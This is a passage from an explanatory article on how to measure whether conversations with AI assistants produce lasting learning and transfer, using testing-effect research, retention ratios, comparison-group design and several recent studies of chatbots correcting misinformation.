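People who do no better, or even worse, during or just after study can remember more later. In one experiment, high-school students learned French vocabulary either in a single 30-minute session or in 10 minutes a day for three days. Their scores were almost identical immediately afterwards, but a week later the students who had spread out their study remembered more. In another, people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. Those who practised one kind at a time solved more problems during practice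 than those who got the four kinds mixed together, but the mixed group did better on a test a week later.

Most of this research is about how to schedule practice, and a conversation about painkillers involves hardly any, but the same problem could easily arise with an assistant. Users who read a fluent explanation that requires no effort may answer questions very well a minute later, but do worse after a week than users who had to work something out during the conversation. An immediate test could favor the wrong version of the assistant for the same reason that star ratings could.

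### A test is also a lesson

If everyone takes a test at the end of the conversation and again three weeks later, the first test changes the result of the second, because retrieving something from memory makes it easier to remember later. Psychologists call this the testing effect.

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read short passages about the sun and sea otters. Students then spent a second period rereading one passage, while for the other they wrote down everything they could remember, without being told what they had got right. Five minutes later, they recalled 81% of the reread passage and 75% of the other. The order reversed among students who returned after two days, who recalled 54% of the reread passage and 68% of the other. Those who returned after a week recalled 42% and 56%.

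A second experiment, with 180 students, divided the time into four periods:

| What students did in the four periods | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read the passage in all four | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, then took one test | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, then took three tests | 71% | 61% |

Students in the first group read the passage about 14 times, and those in the last group read it fewer than four times. Students in the first group were also the most confident that they would remember the passage in a week, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 against 4.0 for the last group, but they remembered the least.

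These students wrote out whole passages from memory, which is much harder than judging ten statements. McDaniel, Roediger and McDermott point out in *Generalizing test-enhanced learning from the laboratory to the classroom* that recall tests generally strengthen memory more than recognition tests do. But a recognition test can still have an effect. In Butler and Roediger's *Testing improves long-term retention in a simulated classroom setting*, a multiple-choice test soon after a lecture improved students' answers a month later.

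Repeated testing can make an effect look more durable than it is. Bad News is an online game that teaches players to spot the techniques of misinformation. In one experiment, players who rated headlines at regular intervals kept their improvement for at least three months. In another experiment, without the regular ratings, the improvement was no longer detectable after two months. These were separate experiments, so the ratings may not be the only reason for the difference.

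If the company in the painkiller study gave an early quiz, it would be measuring the effect of a conversation plus a quiz, but its ordinary users get only the conversation. The quiz could also help one version more than the other, because people can only practise remembering what they learned.

The best remedy is to randomly assign half of each version's users to take both tests and the other half to take only the later one. In an invented example, users who took only the later test average 6.4 correct statements after three weeks with version A and 6.8 with version B, while those who took both tests average 6.7 and 7.4. The earlier test has added 0.3 statements for A and 0.6 for B. Ordinary users don't take that test, so the difference that matters to them is 0.4, but a company that had given everyone both tests would have reported 0.7. If version B ended every conversation with its own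 quiz, that quiz would be part of the product, and the comparison should include its effect.

The other remedy is to use different statements each time. Everyone judges five statements on the day and another five after three weeks, and half of the participants get the two sets in the opposite order, in case one set is harder. This needs fewer people, but it gives less protection against the first test affecting the second. A question about the maximum dose may lead someone to read the whole leaflet, which would improve their later answers to the other statements.

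### A study with two wordings and two delays

Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used fresh questions in this way in *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, which tested videos rather than conversations. Women in Delhi with little schooling watched a 12-minute AI-generated video in Hindi that corrected ten false beliefs, such as that vaccines cause infertility. The presenter looked like either a woman from their own community or a Western woman, and the script was the same. The analysis covers 434 women, including a comparison group of 84 who saw no video.

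The researchers wrote two differently worded questions about each belief. Women answered five questions before the video, and the same five plus five new ones straight after it. Two weeks later they got those ten and five more, and at three weeks all twenty. A new wording helps to show whether someone has taken in the correction or just remembers a particular sentence. (It is still a question about a claim that the video covered, which is easier than working out something new.)

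Scores ran from −1 for full belief in the misinformation to +1 for full rejection. On the original five questions, scores rose immediately by 0.121 among women who saw the local presenter and by 0.064 among those who saw the Western presenter. After three weeks, they were 0.139 and 0.072 above their starting levels.

The study can't establish whether the apparent lack of fading is real, because the comparison group answered questions only once, at the start. It is therefore unknown how much that group's answers would have improved through repeated questioning or talking to neighbours. By the third week, the other women were answering the original questions for the fourth time.

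The headline result, that the local presenter reduced belief in misinformation by 30% relative to the comparison group, also overstates the effect. Women in the local-presenter group scored 0.285 higher than the comparison group after the video, but they had already scored 0.164 higher before it, so more than half of the difference existed before they watched the video.

The results for the new wordings were also unclear. The local-presenter group scored 0.123 above the comparison group on them straight after the video, but neither video showed an advantage once Rani and colleagues took each woman's starting point into account. Individual answers were very unstable, with a correlation of only 0.24 between sessions. From measurements this noisy, researchers can learn something about the average of a large group but almost nothing about whether a particular woman kept what she had learned.

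### The retention ratio

With a comparison group at both tests, researchers can calculate how much of an effect survives:

*retention ratio = difference between the groups at the delayed test / difference between the groups at the immediate test*

Suppose that people who talked to an assistant get 70% of the statements right immediately afterward and the comparison group gets 50%, an advantage of 20 points. Three weeks later the scores are 57% and 45%, an advantage of 12 points. The retention ratio is 12/20 = 0.6. Calculating it from the assistant users' scores alone would have given about 0.8 (57/70).

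The ratio can fall below 1 because the comparison group caught up, even if the users forgot nothing. If the users had stayed at 70% while the comparison group learned some facts elsewhere and rose to 58%, the advantage would also have shrunk to 12 points. It is best to report all four scores, so that readers can see which group changed.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the first effect is small, because any error in the number at the bottom has a large effect on the result. Say that each difference has a margin of error of 4 points and that different people took the two tests. The ratio's margin of error is then roughly

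*(4 / immediate difference) × √(1 + ratio²)*

With differences of 20 and 12 points, the ratio is 0.6 and the margin of error is 0.23, so the true ratio is probably between about 0.4 and 0.8. With differences of 4 and 2.4 points, the ratio is again 0.6, but the margin is 1.17, so the effect could have disappeared, reversed or grown by as much as three-quarters. Even this margin understates the uncertainty, because the true first difference could be zero, and the ratio would then be undefined.

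In the video study, the local presenter's advantage over the Western one, adjusted for starting scores, was 0.099 immediately, −0.053 after two weeks and 0.129 after three. Dividing each later figure by the first gives retention ratios of about −0.5 and 1.3, but no plausible pattern of forgetting would erase an advantage in two weeks and restore it in the third.

A high ratio can accompany a small lasting advantage. Keeping 90% of a 3-point advantage leaves people 2.7 points ahead, while keeping half of a 20-point advantage leaves them 10 points ahead. A company choosing between two versions should look at the late difference first and use the ratio to understand how it came about.

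### Less learned, or faster forgotten?

When one group does worse on a delayed test, its members may have learned less in the first place or forgotten more quickly. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, ran an experiment at the University of New South Wales that helps separate these explanations. Computer science students had half an hour to complete three short C programming tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them, with an adjustment to balance the sexes, to a group that could use ChatGPT (running GPT-4.5) or one that could use Google with its AI features switched off. The analysis covers 55 students.

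Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for those with web search. Everyone then answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered the same ten again 48 hours later.

| | Straight after | After 48 hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 41% | 39% | −2 points |
| Web search | 53% | 52% | −1 point |
| Gap | 12 points | 13 points | +1 point |

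Of the final 13-point gap between the groups, 12 points were already there at the end of the session, so the gap arose during learning. If ChatGPT had made students forget faster, the gap would have started small and grown. It grew by only one point, which is well within what chance could produce.

The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the tasks, an average of 16 minutes compared with 24. Bergh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the students remembered less because they thought less about the code or because they saw less of it. About half the ChatGPT group pasted in the instructions and accepted the solution, while the rest wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check it. Some questions were about details of the submitted code. For the first, students had to recall a line of it, which is hard for someone who didn't write any.

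The experiment provides much less evidence about forgetting, because the students forgot very little with either tool. The immediate quiz may be part of the reason, since it used open questions, which strengthen memory most, and the quiz two days later repeated them. The students also knew in advance about the follow-up. A group that took only the later quiz might have forgotten more, and the two tools might have differed after three weeks.

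Comparing rates of forgetting is harder when the groups start further apart and forget more. Suppose one group falls from 80% to 60% and another from 40% to 25%. The first has lost more points (20 against 15) but a smaller share of what it knew (25% against 38%). Psychologists have argued for decades about which comparison is right. *Measuring forgetting* describes two sides. One holds that the amount people first learn doesn't affect how fast they forget, and the other that researchers can't compare rates unless the groups start level. Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues (2022) sided with the first in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*. The New South Wales result doesn't depend on which side is right, since both groups kept at least 95% of their first score.

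The maker of an assistant needs to know whether users forgot the facts or never learned them. A reminder may be all that users need if they forgot, but if they never learned the facts, the conversation itself has to change, because later reminders would have little to build on.

### Choosing the delay

The best starting point for choosing the delay is when people will need the knowledge. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a trial that taught students in a university programming course how to use AI for learning. The researchers included the delayed test in the final exam, which students took on paper, without AI, about six weeks after the lesson. For questions about a ballot measure, the natural test date is polling day. Someone who asks about ibuprofen for a headache needs the answer within minutes, and probably again at their next headache or cold, which could be weeks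 or months away.

The test date has to be more exact when knowledge is fading quickly. On the power curve fitted to Ebbinghaus's data, savings fall by about 9 percentage points between day 1 and day 8, but by less than 1 point between day 21 and day 28. A participant who opens the painkiller test a few days late will therefore not distort the result much, but the same lateness would matter a great deal in a test planned for the next day. For the same reason, it makes more sense to choose between delays of two days, two weeks and three months than between three weeks and four.

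The longer the wait, the more people will read, hear or ask about the subject elsewhere. The company should want to measure some of the effect of this outside learning. If everyone learns about a recalled medicine from the news within a month, the conversation gave its users a head start but no lasting advantage. However, other events also add noise to the scores, and a user may ask the assistant about the same subject again. The company should record these later conversations, because a second encounter with a fact can matter more than the first.

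The experiment by Cepeda and colleagues shows that the best time for a second encounter depends strongly on when the test takes place. Participants learned the 32 facts until they had recalled each one correctly, reviewed them between a few minutes and 105 days later, and took the final test 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after the review. Of the gaps tried, the best for recall were 1, 11, 21 and 21 days respectively. Spaced-repetition software relies on this spacing effect.

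Suppose the company is comparing two reminders about painkillers, one sent the day after the conversation and one sent three weeks after. If painkiller facts behave like these, the next-day reminder would do better on a test a week after the reminder, and the three-week reminder would do better on a test a year later. Each result would be correct for its delay, but a company that ran only one of the tests could easily assume that its result held for other delays too.

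Testing at two delays is therefore better than testing at one. A late test alone can't distinguish people who learned little from people who forgot a lot, and an early test alone can favor a condition that does worse later, as it would have with the reread passages. Randomly assigning each person to one of the two tests keeps the early test from influencing the late one, but leaves fewer people taking each.

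Two early tests cannot replace a late one. The exponential and power curves agreed exactly on days 1 and 6, but by day 31 the exponential curve gave 6% and the power curve 20%. If the company wants to know what users will believe about painkillers in three months, it has to ask them in three months. Some trials of conversations with AI have already waited one or two months. For the painkiller study, a sensible plan would be to test a random third of users after two days and the rest after three weeks, so that the larger group is tested at the delay that matters for the decision.

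## Testing judgement on new questions without the assistant

Three weeks after a conversation, a user may still remember that their cold remedy contains paracetamol. This is a lasting gain, but only on one fact. The user's next question may be about an unfamiliar product in a foreign pharmacy, or a post claiming that herbal painkillers can't harm the liver. Whether the conversation helps then depends on transfer, which means applying what the user learned to questions the conversation didn't cover.

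People can remember a correction by remembering only its conclusion, but to judge a new claim they need a method, such as reading the list of active ingredients and adding up the doses, or enough general knowledge to work out the answer. If an assistant gives them conclusions, they may never have a reason to practise the method.

### What a transfer test needs

The painkiller company could show users the label of a product they are unlikely to have discussed and ask whether it is safe to take straight after two paracetamol tablets. For a harder question about other drugs, it could show the labels of a sleeping tablet and an allergy tablet that both contain diphenhydramine, and ask whether they are safe to take together. Users who have learned to compare ingredients would have an advantage on that question over those who have only memorized the fact about cold remedies.

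As with the other statements, the company should choose these questions without looking at the conversations.

New questions can also be harder or easier than the old ones. Suppose people who have never used the assistant get 70% right on one set and 60% on another. If everyone takes the first set in week 0 and the second in week 4, scores will fall by 10 points even though nobody's judgement has got worse. The company can try the questions out beforehand to build sets with the same average score. It can also give different participants different sets in each session, and swap them in the next.

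A comparison group that never had access to the assistant should take the same tests on the same days, so that boredom, practice at the task and events in the news affect both groups.

### A month of judging news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study separate from the one with videos in Delhi, tested transfer over a month. The analysis covers 67 people in the United States and Britain. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. At the end of each session, they judged four new items alone.

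When people started out wrong about an item, they changed their answer in 81% of conversations with the chatbot, and accuracy on the discussed items rose by 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and almost all of the loss was on fake items. People didn't get more of the real items right, as they should have if they had just become more trusting.

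The items people judged at the start of each session better reflect lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since the previous conversation. Accuracy on those items was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so there was no clear change.

The 15.3-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even with only 67 people judging four new items each, because the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 8.5 points. But the data can't show that people declined more on the test after the chatbot than on the test before it, since the two falls differ by 8.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12. The paper also reports 4,536 ratings, which is hard to reconcile with a design under which 67 people would have given fewer than 2,700.

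A bigger problem is that every participant used the chatbot. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that without a group doing the same task alone, they can't tell what caused the decline. They suggest fatigue as one possibility. Tiredness at the end of each session would have lowered the week 0 scores too, so it can't explain the decline by itself. But paid participants could easily have cared less by their third 40-minute session.

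Harder items could also explain this result. The researchers divided 49 items among the sessions, and their analysis adjusts for differences between people but not between items. If each session had its own set, a few especially convincing fakes in the last session could have produced it.

The study therefore gives no sign that three sessions taught people to spot fakes, and only weak evidence that the sessions made them worse at it. Yet over the month, 18 of the 67 participants went from scepticism to saying that the AI was teaching them.

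In an exploratory analysis, when the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fakes during the conversation but better on new fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). But the researchers compared 21 kinds of conversational move with several outcomes, so some correlations of this size would appear by chance.

### Repeated claims and new ones

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with the comparison group that the MIT study lacked. They built a fact-checking assistant and randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. One group got a ready-made verdict with its sources, another used a guided version in which they chose how to investigate a claim and gave their own view at each step, and the comparison group read unrelated news. One of the true claims was that the language app Duolingo had apologized for a German lesson calling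 J.K. Rowling mean. About ten days later, those who returned judged five claims from the first session and five new ones without the assistant.

| | Repeated claims, first session | Repeated claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with sources | 85.2% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided investigation | 84.1% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 58.2% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

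The verdict group's advantage over the comparison group on the repeated claims shrank from 27.0 points to 8.2, a retention ratio of 0.30. The ratio for the guided group was 0.35. Neither group had any advantage on the new claims. The margin of error on those differences is about 8 points, so a small amount of transfer could have gone undetected, but not an amount close to the gain people showed while using the assistant.

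The table also shows why scores on old and new questions need a comparison group. That group did 12 points better on the new claims than on the repeated ones, so the new claims were probably easier. Repetition may also have made the old claims harder, because people tend to find a claim more believable the second time they see it. Without the comparison group, the verdict group's slightly better score on the new claims would look like successful transfer.

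The guided version was meant to teach people to check claims for themselves. Its users tried more ways of checking, but this made no detectable difference to their accuracy ten days later. Going through the steps with a program that fetches and organizes the evidence may be too different from doing them alone.

Churina and colleagues later recruited another 321 people, who checked the claims themselves using the web. Ten days afterwards, they got 77.1% of the new claims right, far more than any other group. The researchers conclude that practising alone is a more promising way to build lasting skill than using either version of the assistant.

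That may be true, but participants were not randomly assigned to this group, and fewer than half of its members returned for the second test. Those who returned had scored 75.8% in the first session, when they could search the web, and they did just as well on the second test, which was supposed to be unaided. They could have become much better judges of news in one sitting, or some of them could have searched the web again out of habit. The paper describes no check that would distinguish between these explanations.

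### Practising with and without help

Judging claims is partly a skill, so trials of other skills are relevant. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal PNAS in 2025) describes the school mathematics trial mentioned at the start. Turkish high-school students practised with only their notes and textbook or with one of two assistants built on GPT-4. One assistant was a plain chat window, and the other was a tutor, designed with teachers, that gave hints instead of solutions. The students then took an exam in the same session without any help.

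During practice, students with plain GPT-4 did 48% better than those with only notes and a textbook, and students with the tutor did 127% better. On the exam, the plain GPT-4 group did 17% worse than the textbook group. The tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found similar losses among adults. Across three trials with 1,222 people, some participants worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which then disappeared without warning. Everyone worked on the final three problems alone.

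| Trial | Correct after using AI | Correct, comparison group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first trial is misleading because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and participants with AI could solve three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a short test given before the practice, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipped problems in that trial was small enough to be due to chance.

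In that second trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% right at the end, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, about the same as the comparison group. People chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't prove that asking for hints caused the higher scores.

These are not pure tests of transfer either. One of the three final fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice, and anyone who got it wrong then had seen the solution. The tests also took place within minutes of participants losing the AI, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the losses would last for hours or days.

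A trial that did test students after a delay found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT and other AI tools. On a short test taken straight afterwards without any help, that group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other students. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead on ten different questions about the same subject.

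The retention ratio is 0.76, but it is very uncertain because the first difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. Still, the result is hard to dismiss because almost everyone returned and staff supervised the sessions. Contractor and Reyes also compared their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomized experiments, and the average effect of AI on learning was positive, at 0.18 SD.

The difference is probably due to what the AI replaced. Fractions take practice, and a person who asks the AI in a sidebar for the answer gets none. The undergraduates had to learn facts and ideas, and most of those who used AI had it explain concepts. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Learning about painkillers is more like studying carbon capture than doing fractions, so the company has some reason to hope for gains on new questions about the same medicines. Those results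 provide little evidence about whether users would get better at judging health claims in general, which is closer to what the news studies tested.

### If people will keep the assistant

Many people now have an AI assistant on their phone, so it is fair to ask why their judgement without it matters. We don't judge accountants by how well they do arithmetic without a calculator. If a user can ask about every new medicine and get a correct answer in seconds, their safety depends on how accurate they are with the assistant, and an unaided test measures a situation they may rarely face.

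This argument is strongest for questions that people know they need to ask. Someone who wrongly feels sure that a cold remedy contains no paracetamol has no reason to check. Users also need some knowledge of their own to notice when an assistant is wrong, and a test taken with the assistant can hide a lack of it. In the MIT study, the researchers removed the 6 of 55 items that their system misclassified, so participants never had to reject a wrong verdict.

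The company can run both tests. After three weeks, it randomly assigns half of A's users and half of B's to answer new questions alone, while the others may consult the assistant if they wish. Everyone who takes the aided test should get the same version, or the result will mix what users learned with how good their assistant is that day. The questions should include some that this version gets wrong. In an invented example, the average scores out of ten are:

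| | Alone | With the assistant available |
|---|---|---|
| Users of A | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Users of B | 6.6 | 8.4 |

The unaided scores show what people took away from the earlier conversation, and B is better by 0.6. The aided scores show how well people and the assistant do together, and the earlier conversation makes no difference to that. Which result matters more depends on how often people ask. If they would check a share *c* of such questions in daily life, then roughly

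*B's advantage in practice = (1 − c) × unaided difference + c × aided difference*

With *c* = 0.3, this is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42. The formula assumes that people check easy and hard questions equally often, which is unlikely, so it is worth recording which questions the aided group looked up. Even then, people probably check more during a test than in a pharmacy.

Giving the same people both the aided and unaided tests would require fewer participants. They should take the unaided test first, because the assistant could teach them something during the aided one, and the two tests should use different questions.

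### Looked-up and machine-written answers

The test measures participants' own judgement only if they take it without help. At home, they can search for an answer, paste the question into a chatbot, or have an AI agent open the link and fill in the whole form. If an agent takes the test, the score doesn't measure the participant's judgement at all.

*Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) points out that language models do especially well on questions about memorized facts, and recommends designing unsupervised tests on the assumption that people will use AI. Much of the painkiller test consists of such questions.

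Cheating can hide a real difference between assistants. Suppose users of assistant A would get 60% of the questions right without help and users of assistant B would get 66%, but 30% of each group look everything up and get 95%. The averages become 70.5% and 74.7%, so the difference shrinks from 6 points to 4.2.

Looking things up can also create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose both groups would score 60% alone, and people who look things up score 95%. If 40% of one group look things up and only 20% of the other do, the groups will score 74% and 67%. This is a particular danger when comparing people who have just got used to asking an assistant with people who haven't.

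The simplest precaution is to ask people not to look anything up and give them no reason to. Liu and colleagues did this, telling participants that their pay didn't depend on correct answers. They also required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use, but a chatbot can easily write fractions.

Several other checks catch some of the cheating:

- The company can ask afterwards whether people had help, and promise that the answer won't affect their payment.
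- It can include a question that almost nobody can answer from memory but anyone can look up, such as the molar mass of ibuprofen. A correct answer suggests outside help, unless the participant is a chemist.
- The test page can record when people switch to another tab, paste text or answer implausibly fast. None of this detects a second device.
- Software can flag open answers that a model may have written.

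Attention checks are of limited use for confirming that people are answering without an assistant. One check used by Liu and colleagues told people to select option 10 on a scale. This catches people who aren't reading, but a language model can easily follow the instruction.

Software that detects AI text can also give results that are hard to interpret. Contractor and Reyes ran a detector on essays that students wrote in supervised rooms. It flagged 12.8% of the text from students who were not allowed to use AI, and they could not tell how much of this was cheating and how much was false alarms.

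Deleting everyone who fails a check is also risky, because if one version of the assistant makes people more likely to look things up, the remaining groups will no longer be comparable. This happened with the exclusions in Liu's first trial. The company should report the result for everyone who took the test, then show how much it changes without the suspicious answers.

Supervision is the strongest protection against people getting help, but it is expensive. Contractor and Reyes had two staff members in each room, and AI access still led to more rule-breaking on the first test, though not enough to explain most of the gain. The painkiller company could supervise a random few hundred of its users, in person or by video, and test the rest at home. If scores are much higher at home than under supervision, people at home are probably getting help, and the company should compare A with B using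 the supervised group, even though it is smaller.

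## Comparing with people who did not have the conversation

The easiest way for the company to judge its assistant is to test users before the conversation and again three weeks later, and treat the difference as the assistant's effect. This takes only one group, and every user gets an answer about their tablets. But it can show a large improvement even when the assistant has changed nothing.

### Why before-and-after scores mislead

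Suppose the company wants to know whether the assistant can correct a common mistake. It finds users who give "Ibuprofen is gentler on the stomach than paracetamol" a 90% chance of being true, and has them talk to the assistant about it. Three weeks later, their average answer is 79%. Their average might well have fallen that far even if they had never used the assistant.

The group's average falls because people don't give the same answer every time. A rating reflects a fairly stable belief plus whatever affected the person that day, such as an advert they had just seen or a careless click. By choosing people with very high ratings, the company has picked many whose answers happened to be higher than usual. Next time, their answers will tend to be closer to their usual level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

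If ratings across all users have the same average and spread on both occasions, the expected second rating is roughly

*average + r × (first rating − average)*

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. With an average of 50 and a correlation of 0.73, someone who first answers 90 should answer about 50 + 0.73 × 40 = 79 the next time. Someone who answers 70 should come down to about 65, and someone who answers 10 should go up to about 21. If the company gave a lesson to everyone who did badly on a first quiz, their scores would rise for the same reason, even if the lesson was useless.

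The correlation of 0.73 comes from a pilot study in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025). People rated 16 misconceptions about psychology, such as "We only use 10% of our brain's full potential", from 0 to 100, and rated them again ten days later. In the main trial, one group chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. The group's average rating for the misconception each member had believed most strongly was 89 before the chat, 85 straight after it, 78 ten days later and 75 after two months, although nobody had tried to correct their beliefs.

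The group's average across all 16 statements was about 46.5 at the start, so the formula predicts 78 after ten days. The match with the actual result is partly luck, because each statement has its own average and some people may have looked up the answers after the first survey. But it shows that regression to the mean could explain most or all of the drop.

The drop was much smaller on the same day, probably because people remembered their answers from a few minutes earlier. A before-and-after comparison is therefore most misleading at the longer delays needed to measure lasting knowledge.

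A public website called DebunkBot shows how hard such scores are to interpret. Visitors describe a conspiracy theory they find credible, rate their certainty, talk to a chatbot that argues against it, and rate their certainty again. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that 61% of those who finished were less certain afterwards, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain. Everyone talked to the same kind of chatbot, so we can't know how many would have moved in each direction without the conversation. The site also set the slider to 50 by default, so a visitor who first chose 90 and later clicked through without moving it would count as having lost 40 points of certainty.

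Even in a proper experiment, regression to the mean can distort results for subgroups. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had chatbots discuss claims of fraud in the 2020 American election with Republicans who believed those claims. The paper reports that the strongest believers changed their minds most. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern even if the conversations had no effect, so the useful comparison is between strong believers who discussed the claim and equally strong believers who did not.

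A randomly assigned comparison group removes the problem. The company first finds everyone who answered 90%, then randomly chooses which of them talk to the assistant about ibuprofen. Both groups should drift back towards the average by the same amount, so subtracting one group's later score from the other's cancels the drift.

### What the comparison group does instead

The people in the comparison group have to do something, even if that means going about their day. Each option answers a different question.

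| The comparison group gets | The question |
|---|---|
| No activity | Is the conversation better than leaving people alone? |
| A chat about something else | Does it matter what the conversation is about? |
| A text with the same facts | Does talking add anything to reading? |
| Web search | Is the assistant better than what people used before? |
| Another version of the assistant | Which version should the company release? |

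Comparing users with people who did no activity attributes the effect of the whole session to the assistant. If users think harder about painkillers because a researcher asked them to spend ten minutes on the subject, that counts as part of the assistant's effect. This can still be the right comparison, because many people with a headache would never look anything up if they didn't have the conversation.

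A control group that has an unrelated chat spends the same time using the same technology, so the comparison rules out the explanation that typing to a chatbot makes people less sure of everything. It doesn't equalize the pressure to please the researcher, because people who chatted about an unrelated topic, such as dogs, can't tell which answer the researcher wants.

Giving the other group a text to read puts similar pressure on both groups, but a fair text is hard to write because an assistant chooses its facts in response to the user's questions. If the other group reads a general leaflet, the comparison mixes the effect of talking with the effect of getting more relevant facts. One solution is for the assistant to write a single page in reply to the user's first message and then stop. Another is to give each reader the transcript of someone else's conversation that began with almost the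 same question.

The amount of information matters too. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) compared political conversations with an AI model to a 200-word message written by the same model. GPT-4o's message moved people's opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by about 9. But the persuasive conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words. The extra 3 points could come from the back and forth, or just from hearing more arguments.

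At the other extreme, the text can be a single sentence. Hopkins and colleagues gave one group only a simple statement that their claim about the election was incorrect. The chatbot conversations reduced people's confidence in their claims more than this statement did, so being told they were wrong can't fully explain the reduction.

Web search is the most natural comparison for a company that hopes to replace it. In the British study of political knowledge, chatbots and search produced similar gains. However, several of these studies switched off the AI summaries that search engines now show above their links. This gives a clean comparison between two technologies, but the company learns less about the choice its users face, which is often between two kinds of AI answer.

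Comparing versions of an assistant is the best way to find out why a conversation works. In *Just the facts*, researchers randomly assigned 1,297 people to eight variations of a conversation meant to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. By Corbett and Tangen's account, the conversation had no effect when the chatbot was told to persuade people without using evidence or rational argument, but it still worked when the chatbot just provided facts without trying to persuade. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a similar test with 955 people, in which the conversations still worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

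The better of two versions can still do harm. If version A lowers users' scores by 0.5 statements and version B lowers them by 0.1, B scores 0.4 higher than A, and the company releases an assistant that leaves people slightly worse informed than if they had not had the conversation.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the best-known study of lasting belief change after a conversation with AI, used an unrelated chat as its comparison. The participants were Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They described the theory in their own words, explained why they believed it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two three-round conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, in which the chatbot either argued against the theory by responding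 to the person's own reasons or discussed a neutral subject, such as cats and dogs or the person's experiences with firefighters.

The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average. This would take someone from 80 to 64, so a typical believer became less sure without giving up the theory. Study 1, the first of the two experiments, retested people after ten days and two months, and the effect was still there at the second follow-up. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the chatbot had not discussed, also fell.

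The chatbot's arguments seem to have been accurate. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. This matters because the study measured how much people's belief in a theory fell and had no answer key to check their beliefs against. A fall means their beliefs became more accurate only if the theory was false and they did not pick up new errors.

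The comparison with an unrelated chat makes it very unlikely that regression to the mean explains the result. But people might have changed their minds just as much after reading a good article about their theory, so the comparison doesn't show that they needed a chatbot.

### Errors in the conspiracy study

In 2026, Science issued an expression of concern about the paper. Journals use these formal notices to warn readers about possible problems while they investigate. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two kinds of error that Costello and colleagues found while investigating problems with their public data. They had not applied the rules for including participants as the article described, and a mistake in merging files had added rows to the public dataset that did not belong there. The researchers gave the journal a corrected analysis and reported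 that the results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

Costello and colleagues released corrected data on September 29, 2026. The corrected records contain 2,094 participants (748 in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2), down from the 2,190 reported in the original article. Of the 2,094, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The average reduction in belief is still about 20%, and they still find an effect after two months.

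Errors in deciding whom to include are worrying because exclusions can make the groups no longer comparable, as in the first fractions trial. The corrected archive records how the researchers screened each response and handled people who took part more than once, so others can check the exclusions.

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not involved in the study, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced its results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The article gives no figures, so the replications are stronger evidence that the effect is real than that its size is 20%. The ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, reports a similar result on its website from a separate experiment with 1,224 people who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Those who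 discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up believing it substantially less than two comparison groups did.

### The same trial with three different comparisons

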